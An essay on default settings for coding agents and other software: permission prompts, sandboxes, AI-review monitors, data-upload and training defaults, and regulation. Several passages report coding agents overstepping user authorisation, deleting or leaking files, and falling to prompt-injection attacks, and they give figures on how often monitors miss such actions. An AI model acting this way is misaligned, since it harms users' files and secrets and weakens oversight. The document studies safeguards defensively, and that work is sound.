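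Attackers can also move to easier targets, which would make the second comparison overstate the gain. Suppose an enrolled group and an equal group of other users each suffer 100 break-ins a year. The default prevents 40 in the enrolled group, but attackers then commit 20 more in the other. The enrolled group now has 50% fewer break-ins than the other group (60 against 120), but the total has fallen by only 10%, from 200 to 180.

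Google's two-step verification default probably prevented many break-ins, since the extra step blocks someone who has only a password. Google could have measured the effect by enrolling people in a random order and comparing early accounts with similar accounts not yet enrolled.

### Microsoft's security defaults

In October 2019 Microsoft introduced a package called security defaults for organisations new to its cloud login service. The package requires modern sign-in protocols and, when Microsoft judges it necessary, a second login step. Weinert (2022) reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that the defaults protected more than 30 million organisations, which had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customer organisations overall.

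The overall figure includes the protected organisations, so the gap between them and the rest must have been more than 80%. But most of the protected organisations were new customers rather than a random sample, and they may have been smaller, less attractive to attackers or less dependent on old software. Weinert also does not specify whether the figure counts organisations or accounts. If it counts organisations, size could explain part of the gap, because an organisation with five accounts is less likely to suffer a break-in than one with 5,000 accounts and the same settings.

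Weinert adds that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts had no second login step. The difference in risk this implies depends on how many accounts had one. If 10% of all accounts did, those accounts were about 99% less likely to be hacked than the others. If only 1% did, they were about 90% less likely. Both differences are large, although people who choose a second step probably take other precautions too.

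Early on, Microsoft had applied the defaults to more than 60,000 new organisations, and more than 5,000 others had chosen to turn them on. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to write their own access rules with a tool called Conditional Access rather than to go without protection.

In 2022 Microsoft began extending the defaults to older customers, starting with organisations that had not changed any security settings. Many of these customers did not know the protections existed, so they were the least likely to respond to advice. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or opt out. Weinert expected the change to protect another 60 million accounts.

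### What coding agents may do before anyone changes a setting

A second login step keeps strangers out, but a user has already let the agent in. An agent on a laptop usually has the same access to files as the person who started it. Vendors use three main kinds of default to limit what it can do:

- An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses an action.
- A restricted workspace, enforced by the operating system, prevents the agent's commands from changing files outside the project folder.
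- A network limit prevents those commands from connecting to the internet. It would not stop the agent program itself from sending data to its vendor, as Grok Build did.

A sandbox is a confined area where commands run under limits like the last two. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the defaults of six coding agents. The middle columns of the table cover the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files. Separate rules apply when an agent runs a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system.

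| Agent | Files in the project | Files elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Asks before changing | Asks | Off |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to change | On, with a way out |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with a way out |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before changing | Refuses | Off |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks before changing | Refuses | Off |
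| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |

"With a way out" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent offers to run it again outside.

Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Under the old default, now called Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Automated runs, which may have nobody present to answer, still start in Manual mode. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

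Codex relies more on fixed limits. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a default in which commands have no network access and Codex can make changes only within the workspace. Codex asks before going beyond either limit. It recommends these settings only for version-controlled folders, where users can restore earlier versions of their files, and suggests read-only access elsewhere. It also protects the project's git history from changes. By default, its web searches use stored results, which carry less risk of prompt injection than live pages. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

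### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do.

Even a perfectly attentive user will approve at least 97% of requests if fewer than 3% are harmful, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most requests probably are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer platform appeared irreversible. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, researchers have to include some in their studies.

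Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

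The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the experiment may overstate how much danger users miss. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes stayed the same throughout; repetition seems to make people less attentive.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found a similar lack of attention. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative, and heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. Even so, the result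 gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make people more careful.

Many users eventually stop answering approval prompts. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Some of this rise may be because the people who reach 750 sessions wanted more automation from the start.

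Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That can work when mistakes are slow or reversible, but stepping in is too late once the agent has deleted a disk or leaked a password.

### Why a limit can protect more than a question

A person who reads every prompt can still miss the danger, because a command's text does not show everything it will do. Zhong and colleagues describe a programmer who approves an ordinary command to build a project. The project depends on outside code that an attacker has tampered with, and during the build that code reads the programmer's private access key. If the build runs in a sandbox that cannot read the key, the theft fails even though the programmer approved the command.

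The limit is also more reliable than user review when an agent makes repeated harmful requests. If an agent makes three such requests and the user has an independent 13.6% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all three is about 0.25%. A limit that covers these actions blocks all three.

A limit does not prevent harm inside its boundary, however. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and studied the impact of 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of these, the harm reached beyond the project: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files, and 13% secrets such as passwords. A limit on changing files outside the project could have prevented much of the harm in the first two groups, at most 29% of the 207 cases. It would not have stopped an agent from reading secrets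 or deleting the project itself.

These figures allow a rough comparison. Let r be the share of harmful actions that a safeguard stops when it is on, and x the share of sessions in which the user has switched it off. Across all sessions, the safeguard stops

r × (1 − x).

Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If approval prompts are off in 25% of sessions and users catch 13.6% of the harmful actions they see in the rest, the prompts stop about 10% of harmful actions. A write limit that covers 29% of harm would stop about 22% if users turned it off equally often. They would have to turn it off in about 65% of sessions before it did no better than the prompts.

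The comparison uses public reports, which probably overrepresent dramatic accidents, and the testers' commands, which were obviously dangerous and so should have been easier to catch. It also assumes that the limit never fails. But the prompts' result is so low that the limit would still do better if it covered only half as much harm as estimated.

A sandbox protects less reliably when the user can bypass it. If Codex or Cursor offers to rerun a blocked command without restrictions, the protection depends on the user's answer. A sandbox works better if it blocks few legitimate commands, because the user sees fewer of these offers and has more reason to pay attention to each one.

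### Testing agents with and without a safeguard

Researchers can test a safeguard by giving an agent the same task with it on and off, a comparison that companies cannot easily make with a real break-in. Trajectory Labs did this in a study of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, using a browser connection that it built for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. With full access and no extra checks, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With Codex's Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox, the rate was 5.83%, a reduction of about 69%.

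Without the extra checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so auto mode had little to prevent. No attacks succeeded with it on. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol's two settings still shows that a safeguard can make a large difference when the underlying model is more vulnerable to attack. In June 2026, however, Auto-review was optional in Codex, and approval requests went to the user by default.

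Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed their data to be used for training and analysis. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, the rate of serious harm there would look lower even if auto mode prevented nothing.

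### What protective limits cost

Limits cause problems when they block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not fit the task, including cases where it blocked software tests, project builds or access to a graphics processor. Repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox can lead users to disable it.

OpenAI has seen similar behaviour. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frustrated users switch Codex to full access, which removes the enforced limits. Others approve commands they do not understand or write very broad exceptions. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", even though code in that programming language can do almost anything. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside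 the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user for approval.

By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By contrast, only a few hundred out of tens of thousands of organisations opted out of Microsoft's security defaults. This is likely because Microsoft's second login step interrupts people occasionally, while an agent's permission prompts can interrupt them dozens of times a day.

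People may be more likely to change an agent's protective defaults than the data-sharing defaults in the same product, because every approval prompt reminds them that the setting exists, while background data sharing gives no such reminder.

A looser limit can prevent more harm than a strict one if fewer users switch it off. Suppose a strict limit would stop 80% of harm, but half of users switch it off. It then stops 40% overall. A looser limit that would stop 50% of harm stops 45% overall if 10% of users switch it off. These numbers are hypothetical, but vendors could measure the real ones by randomly assigning new users to limits of different strictness.

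When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets the agent reach expected internet addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*. Routine downloads can then go ahead without a prompt, and users are asked only about the connections most worth checking.

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to reduce the burden on users by prompting them for approval less often. The company reports that users on business plans who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes for review, though eager adopters may have been more productive anyway. In a March test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, auto mode's check missed 17%. Auto mode is probably an improvement for the many people who approve almost everything, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was "arguably a regression" for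 those who review every action carefully.

Letting an agent work freely and making its changes easy to undo may interrupt users less than the usual protections do. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as with the usual protections, and needed fewer answers from the user. However, the study included few harmful tasks, and undoing changes can't reverse the leak of a password that has already left the machine. YoloFS therefore also requires the user's permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

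## Which defaults should AI agents have?

Agents should keep whole-project uploads, training use and access to passwords off until the user agrees to them. They can leave model requests, stripped-down crash reports and limited misuse monitoring on by default. The main reason is that a user can later turn on a feature that was wrongly left off, but she can't undo the upload of a project. The most serious objection is that a vendor that wants the data can talk users out of a protective default, as American banks did with overdrafts.

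### Four ways to choose a default

Legal scholars have long discussed "mimicking" defaults, which copy what most people would choose if they understood the options, so that most people don't have to change anything. Nobody appears to have explained to a large sample of programmers what a whole-project upload contains and then asked whether they want it. Judging by how people answer when apps and websites ask to track them, many would refuse. Following the majority also ignores how much each person has at stake. If 60% of users would accept an upload for slightly better search and 40% would refuse because their clients' contracts forbid it, uploading by default would suit the majority but put the other 40% in breach of contract.

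Another approach is to ask which mistake is easier to undo. Let q be the share of users who would agree to an upload if they understood it, H the harm to someone whose project the agent uploads against her wishes, and B the benefit a willing user loses if the upload is off. If nobody changes the setting before the first session, uploading by default costs (1 − q)H per user and not uploading costs qB. "Off" is then the better default when

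H ÷ B > q ÷ (1 − q).

If 60% of users are willing to have their data uploaded, uploads should be off by default when the harm to each unwilling user is more than 1.5 times the benefit to each willing one. If 90% are willing, the harm has to be more than nine times the benefit. Both conditions seem easy to meet when an agent uploads whole projects. A willing user can turn uploads on the next day and lose only one day's benefit, while an unwilling user may have to replace every credential in the project's history. Reversibility alone cannot settle every case, because no transmission can be undone and a rule based only on reversibility would turn off even a harmless crash report.

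Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner saw defaults as a way to make people disclose what they know. They introduced the idea of a penalty default, which *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines as a rule that fills a gap in a contract in a way at least one party dislikes. That party has to speak up to get different terms. The usual example is an English case from 1854, in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court found that the carrier had no reason to expect the lost business, so he did not have to pay for it. A customer who wants compensation for an unusual loss therefore has to mention the risk beforehand.

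With a coding agent, the vendor knows what the program sends and the user usually does not. If uploads are off by default, a vendor that wants them has to ask, which at least reveals that the feature exists. The vendor can say nothing if they are on by default, and Z.ai's privacy policy did not mention ZCode's background copies. Boardman notes that scholars disagree about which legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults. In practice, a vendor could ask "Improve search results?" and reveal almost nothing about the upload, so the default would need a companion rule on what the vendor must disclose when it asks.

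The remaining option is to require an active choice. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied an American financial company that required new employees to return a form stating whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Only 5% failed to return it. In November 1997, the company replaced the form with a phone line for anyone who wanted to enrol. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher with the form than with the phone line. On average, employees under the phone system took up to thirty months to reach the saving rates that earlier employees had chosen immediately on the form.

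In the model Carroll and colleagues built to explain when this is desirable, an employee's best saving rate is s and the default is d. Each period at the default costs her L = κ(s − d)², where κ sets the scale. Changing the rate takes an effort c that varies from one period to the next, and she acts once c falls below a cutoff c*. Her expected total loss is

E(c | c < c*) + L × P(c > c*) ÷ P(c < c*).

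The first term is the effort she makes when she acts, and the second is what she loses while waiting. An active choice replaces both with E(c), the average effort of deciding straight away. Waiting for a convenient moment has some value, but procrastinators wait too long. An active choice therefore works best when people procrastinate a lot and need different things. A default works better when most people need the same thing, or when its designer knows better than they do what suits them.

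An upload in the first session does nearly all its damage right away, which is a strong reason to ask the user first. But many users who are asked won't know that a project's history can contain passwords they deleted years ago. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, propose choosing defaults by the cost of information, and becoming informed is hard here because a user would have to learn what the history holds, where it goes and how long it stays there. Their model also assumes a designer who wants what is best for users, while a vendor gains from the data. Keeping uploads off and asking only when a feature needs one avoids most of these problems. Users can then see what they would get in return, and people who never use the feature don't have to study the question.

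### The case for collecting data by default

Some data collection protects people other than the user, which is the best argument for having it on by default. But a person who uses an agent to break into computers has a strong reason to turn monitoring off. Suppose 1% of users do this and all of them opt out, along with 14% of everyone else. The vendor would still monitor about 85% of its users but would see none of the misuse. Having monitoring on by default does not help here, because the people misusing the agent are the ones paying attention to the setting. Misuse monitoring therefore makes little sense as a setting users can turn off.

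Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists safety review as a ground for using chats and coding sessions, separate from the user's choice about training. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company may analyse the text to improve its detection of rule-breaking. It keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years, compared with two years for the text, and the same limits apply to its business products. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google keeps all prompts and outputs from its Gemini programming interface for 55 days to detect violations.

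Investigators also need records after something goes wrong. To find out why an agent deleted a database, they have to see what it read, which commands it ran and what came back. When Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, it used only accounts whose settings allowed their data to be used for training and analysis. If sharing had been off by default, the sample would have been smaller and probably less typical, so a protective default makes safety research harder.

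Vendors can recover some of that evidence by asking users for it. Claude Code saves each session on the user's disk, so someone who notices a problem could send the record afterwards. When a user agrees to share a transcript after a session survey, Anthropic removes text that matches known access key patterns before upload, keeps the transcript for up to six months and does not train on it. This approach misses incidents that users don't notice.

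The third benefit is better models. GitHub says that training on users' interactions will help Copilot suggest more secure code and catch more bugs before release, which would make that software safer for everyone who runs it. Its evidence is that acceptance rates rose after it trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, but programmers can accept insecure code too. Employees are also an alternative source of data, since GitHub got this improvement from Microsoft's staff and plans to add its own. GitHub argues that outside users would cover a wider range of work, which is plausible, but it could invite or pay some of them to share their data.

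A vendor loses less by collecting data from fewer people if the value of extra data falls quickly, as it seems to in web search. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's click data would raise the share of results that people click from 23.5% to 24.8%. They describe this part of their work as speculative, and code models may respond differently to extra data. Still, if only 2% of a million users opted in, the vendor would have 20,000 people's sessions to learn from.

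None of these arguments supports uploading whole projects. The vendor can monitor for misuse by examining the prompts that already pass through its servers, and an investigator needs a record of what the agent did more than a copy of every file it could have opened. The extra data would be valuable for training, which explains why a vendor would want it but gives the user no reason to accept the upload. *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that a project's history shows how and why programmers changed their code, and that private projects make good tests because no model has seen them before.

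### Keeping safety monitoring separate from training

Monitoring that users can't turn off is justified only if it stays narrow. If a vendor can also use the data to improve its products, it can cite safety to get around a user's refusal to allow training. Anthropic's policy separates safety monitoring from product training fairly well, but not completely. Anthropic may train models for its Safeguards team on flagged conversations even if the user has refused training. A model that detects malware requests has a much narrower purpose than the next version of Claude, and detectors need real examples. But a user whose harmless session is flagged by mistake still loses the choice she thought she had made.

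Claude Code's check on web addresses shows that a safety feature can need very little data. Before the agent fetches a page, it sends the site's hostname, but not the full address or the page's contents, to Anthropic, which compares the hostname with a list of dangerous sites. The check runs even when a user has turned off all "non-essential" traffic, but a separate documented setting disables it.

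Secret monitoring is harder to defend, even for a good purpose, because users cannot hold a vendor to any limit on monitoring they don't know about. According to 华尔街见闻, Claude Code at one point read signals such as proxy settings and Chinese time zones, sorted users by them, and sent the result back through hidden characters in the instructions to the model. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this was a deliberate experiment against account abuse and distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Announcing the exact signals would have helped people evade the check, but a vendor can keep its method secret and still disclose that it collects location and network signals to detect abuse.

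### How banks undid the overdraft default

Lauren Willis, an American law professor, argues that protective defaults fail when companies oppose them. Her main example is the bank overdraft, in which a bank charges a fee for letting a payment through when the account is empty. Under a federal rule, American banks may charge this fee on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments only if the customer has agreed to overdraft coverage. The default was supposed to protect people on low incomes, who had paid most of the fees.

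*When Nudges Fail* (Credit Slips, 2013), a short account of the research, describes how banks worked against each thing that usually keeps people at a default, which here was having no overdraft coverage. Keeping a default normally takes no effort, so banks made it tiresome by phoning and emailing customers and by putting a screen in front of online banking that asked them to accept coverage. People tend to hold on to what they have, so one bank urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED", as though refusing coverage meant losing something. People also take defaults as advice, so banks openly advised customers to accept coverage. They aimed much of this at frequent overdrafters, who brought in the most money and whom the default was most meant to protect.

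In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) concludes that a protective default will not hold if a motivated company with access to the consumer opposes it, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Defaults in retirement saving held because employers and plan providers generally benefit when employees stay enrolled.

A data-sharing default in a coding agent meets all four conditions. The vendor wants the data, and it has better access to users than any bank does, because its product is open on their screens all day. Few people understand the settings, and many have no firm view about training. Few customers opted out of Microsoft's security defaults, but Microsoft wanted customers to keep them, so this is little evidence of whether a vendor would leave a default alone if it wanted users' files.

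### Three replies

The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, expressed doubt that overdrafts show what Willis says they do. People who often run out of money may have the most use for a payment that goes through, which could explain some of their high rate of acceptance without banks having fooled them. This explanation is weaker for agents, because an overdraft customer gets a service when she agrees, whereas a user who allows training usually gets the same agent as before.

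Willis wants substantive regulation where nudges fail, but Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, prefers well-timed alerts, such as a text message just before a customer incurs a fee. The message is simple and arrives when the customer can still act on it, so she doesn't have to remember anything. An agent could do the same by pausing before its first large upload and stating the size, contents and destination. Such an alert has to be rare to work. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

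Apple's tracking prompt suggests a third reply. App makers opposed it and had access to their users, yet about half or more still refuse tracking. The difference is that Apple controls the prompt and the setting behind it. Willis lists an intermediary among the possible remedies, along with a ban on treating people worse for staying at the default. That ban would affect Google's decision to withhold Gemini's browser tasks from people who turn "Keep activity" off. The operating system could be the intermediary for agents and ask the user before any program sends a large part of a folder elsewhere. But an intermediary has its own interests. Apple, for example, competes with some of the companies it restrains.

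Even if most people turn uploads on, having them off by default means the vendor has to ask first, so users learn about the upload before it happens. Nobody running Grok Build or ZCode learned about it beforehand.

### A default for each feature

The table applies these arguments to eight features. The proposed periods are judgments, since no experiment has compared them.

| Feature | Proposed default | Main reason | Strongest objection |
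| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model requests | On, limited to text the task needs | A cloud agent cannot work without them | Nobody can say exactly what a task needs before it starts |
| Project indexing | On if the index stays on the device; ask before uploading | Search seldom requires a vendor to hold the project | Local indexing is slow for large projects on weak machines |
| Retention | 30 days; longer only if the user chooses | Limits what a breach or court order can expose | Some misuse becomes visible only over months |
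| Training use | Off, with one neutral question after some weeks | Vendors cannot easily remove data from a finished model | Less data, from less typical users, may mean worse models |
| Human review | Off, except for flagged sessions and those the user submits | Private files may concern people who never agreed | Reviewers find failures that no automated check looks for |
| Crash reports | On, without code, prompts or file paths | Low risk, and the repairs help everyone | Error messages can contain private text that filters miss |
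| Misuse monitoring | On with no off switch, but with published limits | Anyone planning misuse would turn it off | Innocent users cannot refuse, and outsiders cannot check the limits |
| Access to secrets | Blocked until the user allows a particular credential | A leaked key can cause harm within minutes | Interrupts routine work, and people may approve without reading |

Project indexing is the hardest default to decide, because agents work better when they can search the whole project. But that search does not need everything ZCode sent. 华尔街见闻 reports that other tools keep their index, snapshots and earlier versions on the user's machine, and that ZCode's documentation now describes producing its project guide from selected code without reading the history. If a project is too large to index on the user's machine, the agent can ask permission to upload it.

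Kochar and colleagues want a stricter retention rule, with vendors deleting data once it is no longer needed for a task, unless the law or the user requires otherwise. Even the "temporary" chats they examined don't meet that standard. Perplexity keeps them for 24 hours, Gemini for 72 hours and Claude for 30 days. A 30-day limit is a compromise between that standard and the needs of investigators, who may not hear about an incident for a week or two. Users could still keep a longer history for themselves, preferably on their own disks.

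People differ widely in whether they want their data used for training, which is a reason to have them choose at sign-up. But a new user hasn't yet seen which files the agent opens, and the customers and relatives mentioned in those files have no say in the choice. The vendor loses little by waiting a few weeks if the user then agrees.

Developers of other programming tools already handle crash reports roughly as the table proposes. SonarSource's *Telemetry and privacy* describes a command-line tool that sends crash reports by default, removes personal file paths, leaves out source code and has a single off switch. The objection about filters is serious for agents, since an agent's error message may quote the line of code that caused the error. A report limited to the error type and the line number in the agent's own code would be safer, though less useful for finding the bug.

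Filters for secrets can also fail because of the order in which a program checks its rules. ZCode had rules to leave out key files and anything over 1 MB. According to 华尔街见闻, it first checked the rule admitting the project's history, so neither filter applied to the history. A block on secrets therefore has to cover old versions of files as well as current ones. It should also depend as little as possible on approval prompts. For example, an agent that publishes a website could use a separate program to log in, so that the agent never receives the password.

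### Making a choice last

A good default does little if its switch controls only part of the data flow. The simplest remedy is one visible switch for transmission, labelled something like "Send only what the model needs". Cline, a coding agent, has one setting for usage and error reports, and turning it off in one Cline product turns it off in the others on the same computer. Claude Code's configuration variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` stops most non-essential traffic at once, but few people will look for it. But with a single switch, someone who objects only to project uploads would also stop crash reports. A vendor could put separate controls beneath the main switch, as long as it overrides them all.

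Updates should also preserve users' choices. GitHub carried over people's earlier opt-outs when it changed its policy, even though the old setting concerned product improvement in general. New features are harder because no old setting covers them. In a prototype by Kochar and colleagues, an update adds an email sender and a behaviour tracker to an assistant six months after sign-up. The system compares both with a saved record of what the user agreed to, and keeps them off until she approves. Vendors can also change settings from their own servers, as xAI did when it switched uploads off without anyone installing an update, so the same rule should apply to those changes.

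The search-engine experiment supports asking people again after they have used a product, but it applies less well to data sharing. Of the participants who actively decided to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, which they had learned by using it. Users learn almost nothing from a month of sharing data, because the agent behaves the same whether or not they share. The delayed question would need to tell them what they couldn't learn from use, perhaps by listing the files the agent opened that month and what the vendor would have kept. Vendors should ask once and treat "no" as final, or the question will become like the screen that banks show customers before online banking.

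华尔街见闻 proposes two measures that would make secret uploads easier to catch. Vendors would publish the addresses their agents contact and the kinds of data sent to each, so that anyone monitoring a network could spot an exception. Agents would also keep a readable log on the user's computer with the size, destination and type of every transmission. A single curious developer found ZCode's archive, so although most users would never open the log, the few who did could be enough to warn the rest.

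The published list and the log both have gaps. An address at a large cloud company reveals little about who controls the storage behind it, and a dishonest or careless vendor could leave uploads out of its own log. Both are most useful alongside an independent record of network traffic, because a mismatch would be evidence of a problem. Organisations can already have Claude Code export its activity records to a system they run. Those records cover usage, costs and the agent's tools, but not everything sent to Anthropic.

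Outside auditors can inspect servers that users cannot see, but their audits go out of date quickly because a vendor may release a new version every week. 华尔街见闻 compares these audits with financial ones and says that no law makes vendors keep records of what left users' computers, and that auditors face no comparable liability for getting it wrong. Publishing source code helps only if users can confirm that the program they installed was built from it. Public records can also disappear. ZCode's release notes for 16 September mentioned reducing the memory used by "repository snapshot uploads", but the entry was gone after the dispute began. An audit would be more useful if it covered every version released in a period and if the vendor had to keep its upload and deletion records for the auditor.

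### Privacy signals between agents

AI agents increasingly pass work to other agents, so a user's setting in one product may not apply in the next. When a travel assistant books a hotel, the user's name and dates may go through a travel agency's agent, a hotel's agent and a booking system, of which she chose only the first. Kochar and colleagues propose attaching her preferences to every message. The two protocols they build on, MCP and A2A, have no field for these preferences, so the proposal puts the Global Privacy Control signal in a part of the message reserved for extra information.

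The proposal starts from data minimisation, which means each agent may collect and pass on only the data the user's task requires unless she opts in to more. Her preferences cover whether an agent may be present at all, what it collects, how others use the data, whether it stays after finishing the task, and which decisions it may make alone. If she has expressed no preference about an action, the agent must ask her, and if she is away, it must not take the action.

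The team built eight prototypes. In one, a patient asks about a blood pressure reading. Without a signal, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform. With the signal, it goes to none of them, and the patient gets the same answer. This shows that the design can work in software whose makers want it to, but not that companies would cooperate or that real products would lose nothing, since the team wrote both the version that follows the signal and the one it replaced.

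A larger weakness is that the signal does little to limit what the company running the agent records. In another prototype, an agent researches a phone on eight publishers' websites. Publishers that honour the signal stop logging the visits, but the AI provider's own log stays almost unchanged. Grok Build and ZCode sent their uploads to the companies that run them, so a signal to websites would have done little about those uploads. Where the agent runs also matters. A user can check whether an agent on her own machine deleted a session, but if the agent runs in the cloud, she has to trust the company.

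As a simpler first step, vendors could publish their missing defaults without waiting for a new protocol. The accompanying audit, conducted in October 2026, found that companies documented the default for only 40% of the settings and actions across 30 AI products, and for 19% of the opt-outs that users had to request from the company.

The history of Do Not Track suggests that the signal will need legal force. A required field in MCP would reach much of the market, since 16 of the 22 companies in the study use MCP in their own products, while only five use A2A. The signal would also need exceptions for legal duties and security, and how much it protects anyone would depend on how broad those exceptions are.

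### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will soon make secure defaults compulsory for much of this software. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, including the maker's own remote processing that the product needs for any of its functions. A coding agent that a company sells in the EU would normally fall under the law, while open-source software that nobody makes money from would not.

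The Act requires makers to supply products in a "secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product. Automatic security updates, where applicable, must be on by default, with a clear and easy way to opt out. What counts as secure depends on the maker's assessment of the product's risks. An agent that can run any command without restriction from first launch would be hard to reconcile with the secure-default requirement, though the Act does not explicitly require a sandbox or an approval prompt for agents.

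Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The rules on default settings apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those rules unless the maker substantially modifies them. Agents change so often that this is likely to happen eventually. Makers that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

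The rule on secure defaults is mostly about attackers, so a training switch preset to "on" could probably satisfy it. The requirement that products process only the data they need for their intended purpose is more relevant to uploads. It covers "personal or other" data, which would include source code that contains no personal data. A vendor might define its product's purpose to include improving its models, much as it could under the GDPR's rule on data protection by default. It would be harder for the vendor to justify an agent processing a project's entire history when the task is only to reply "OK".
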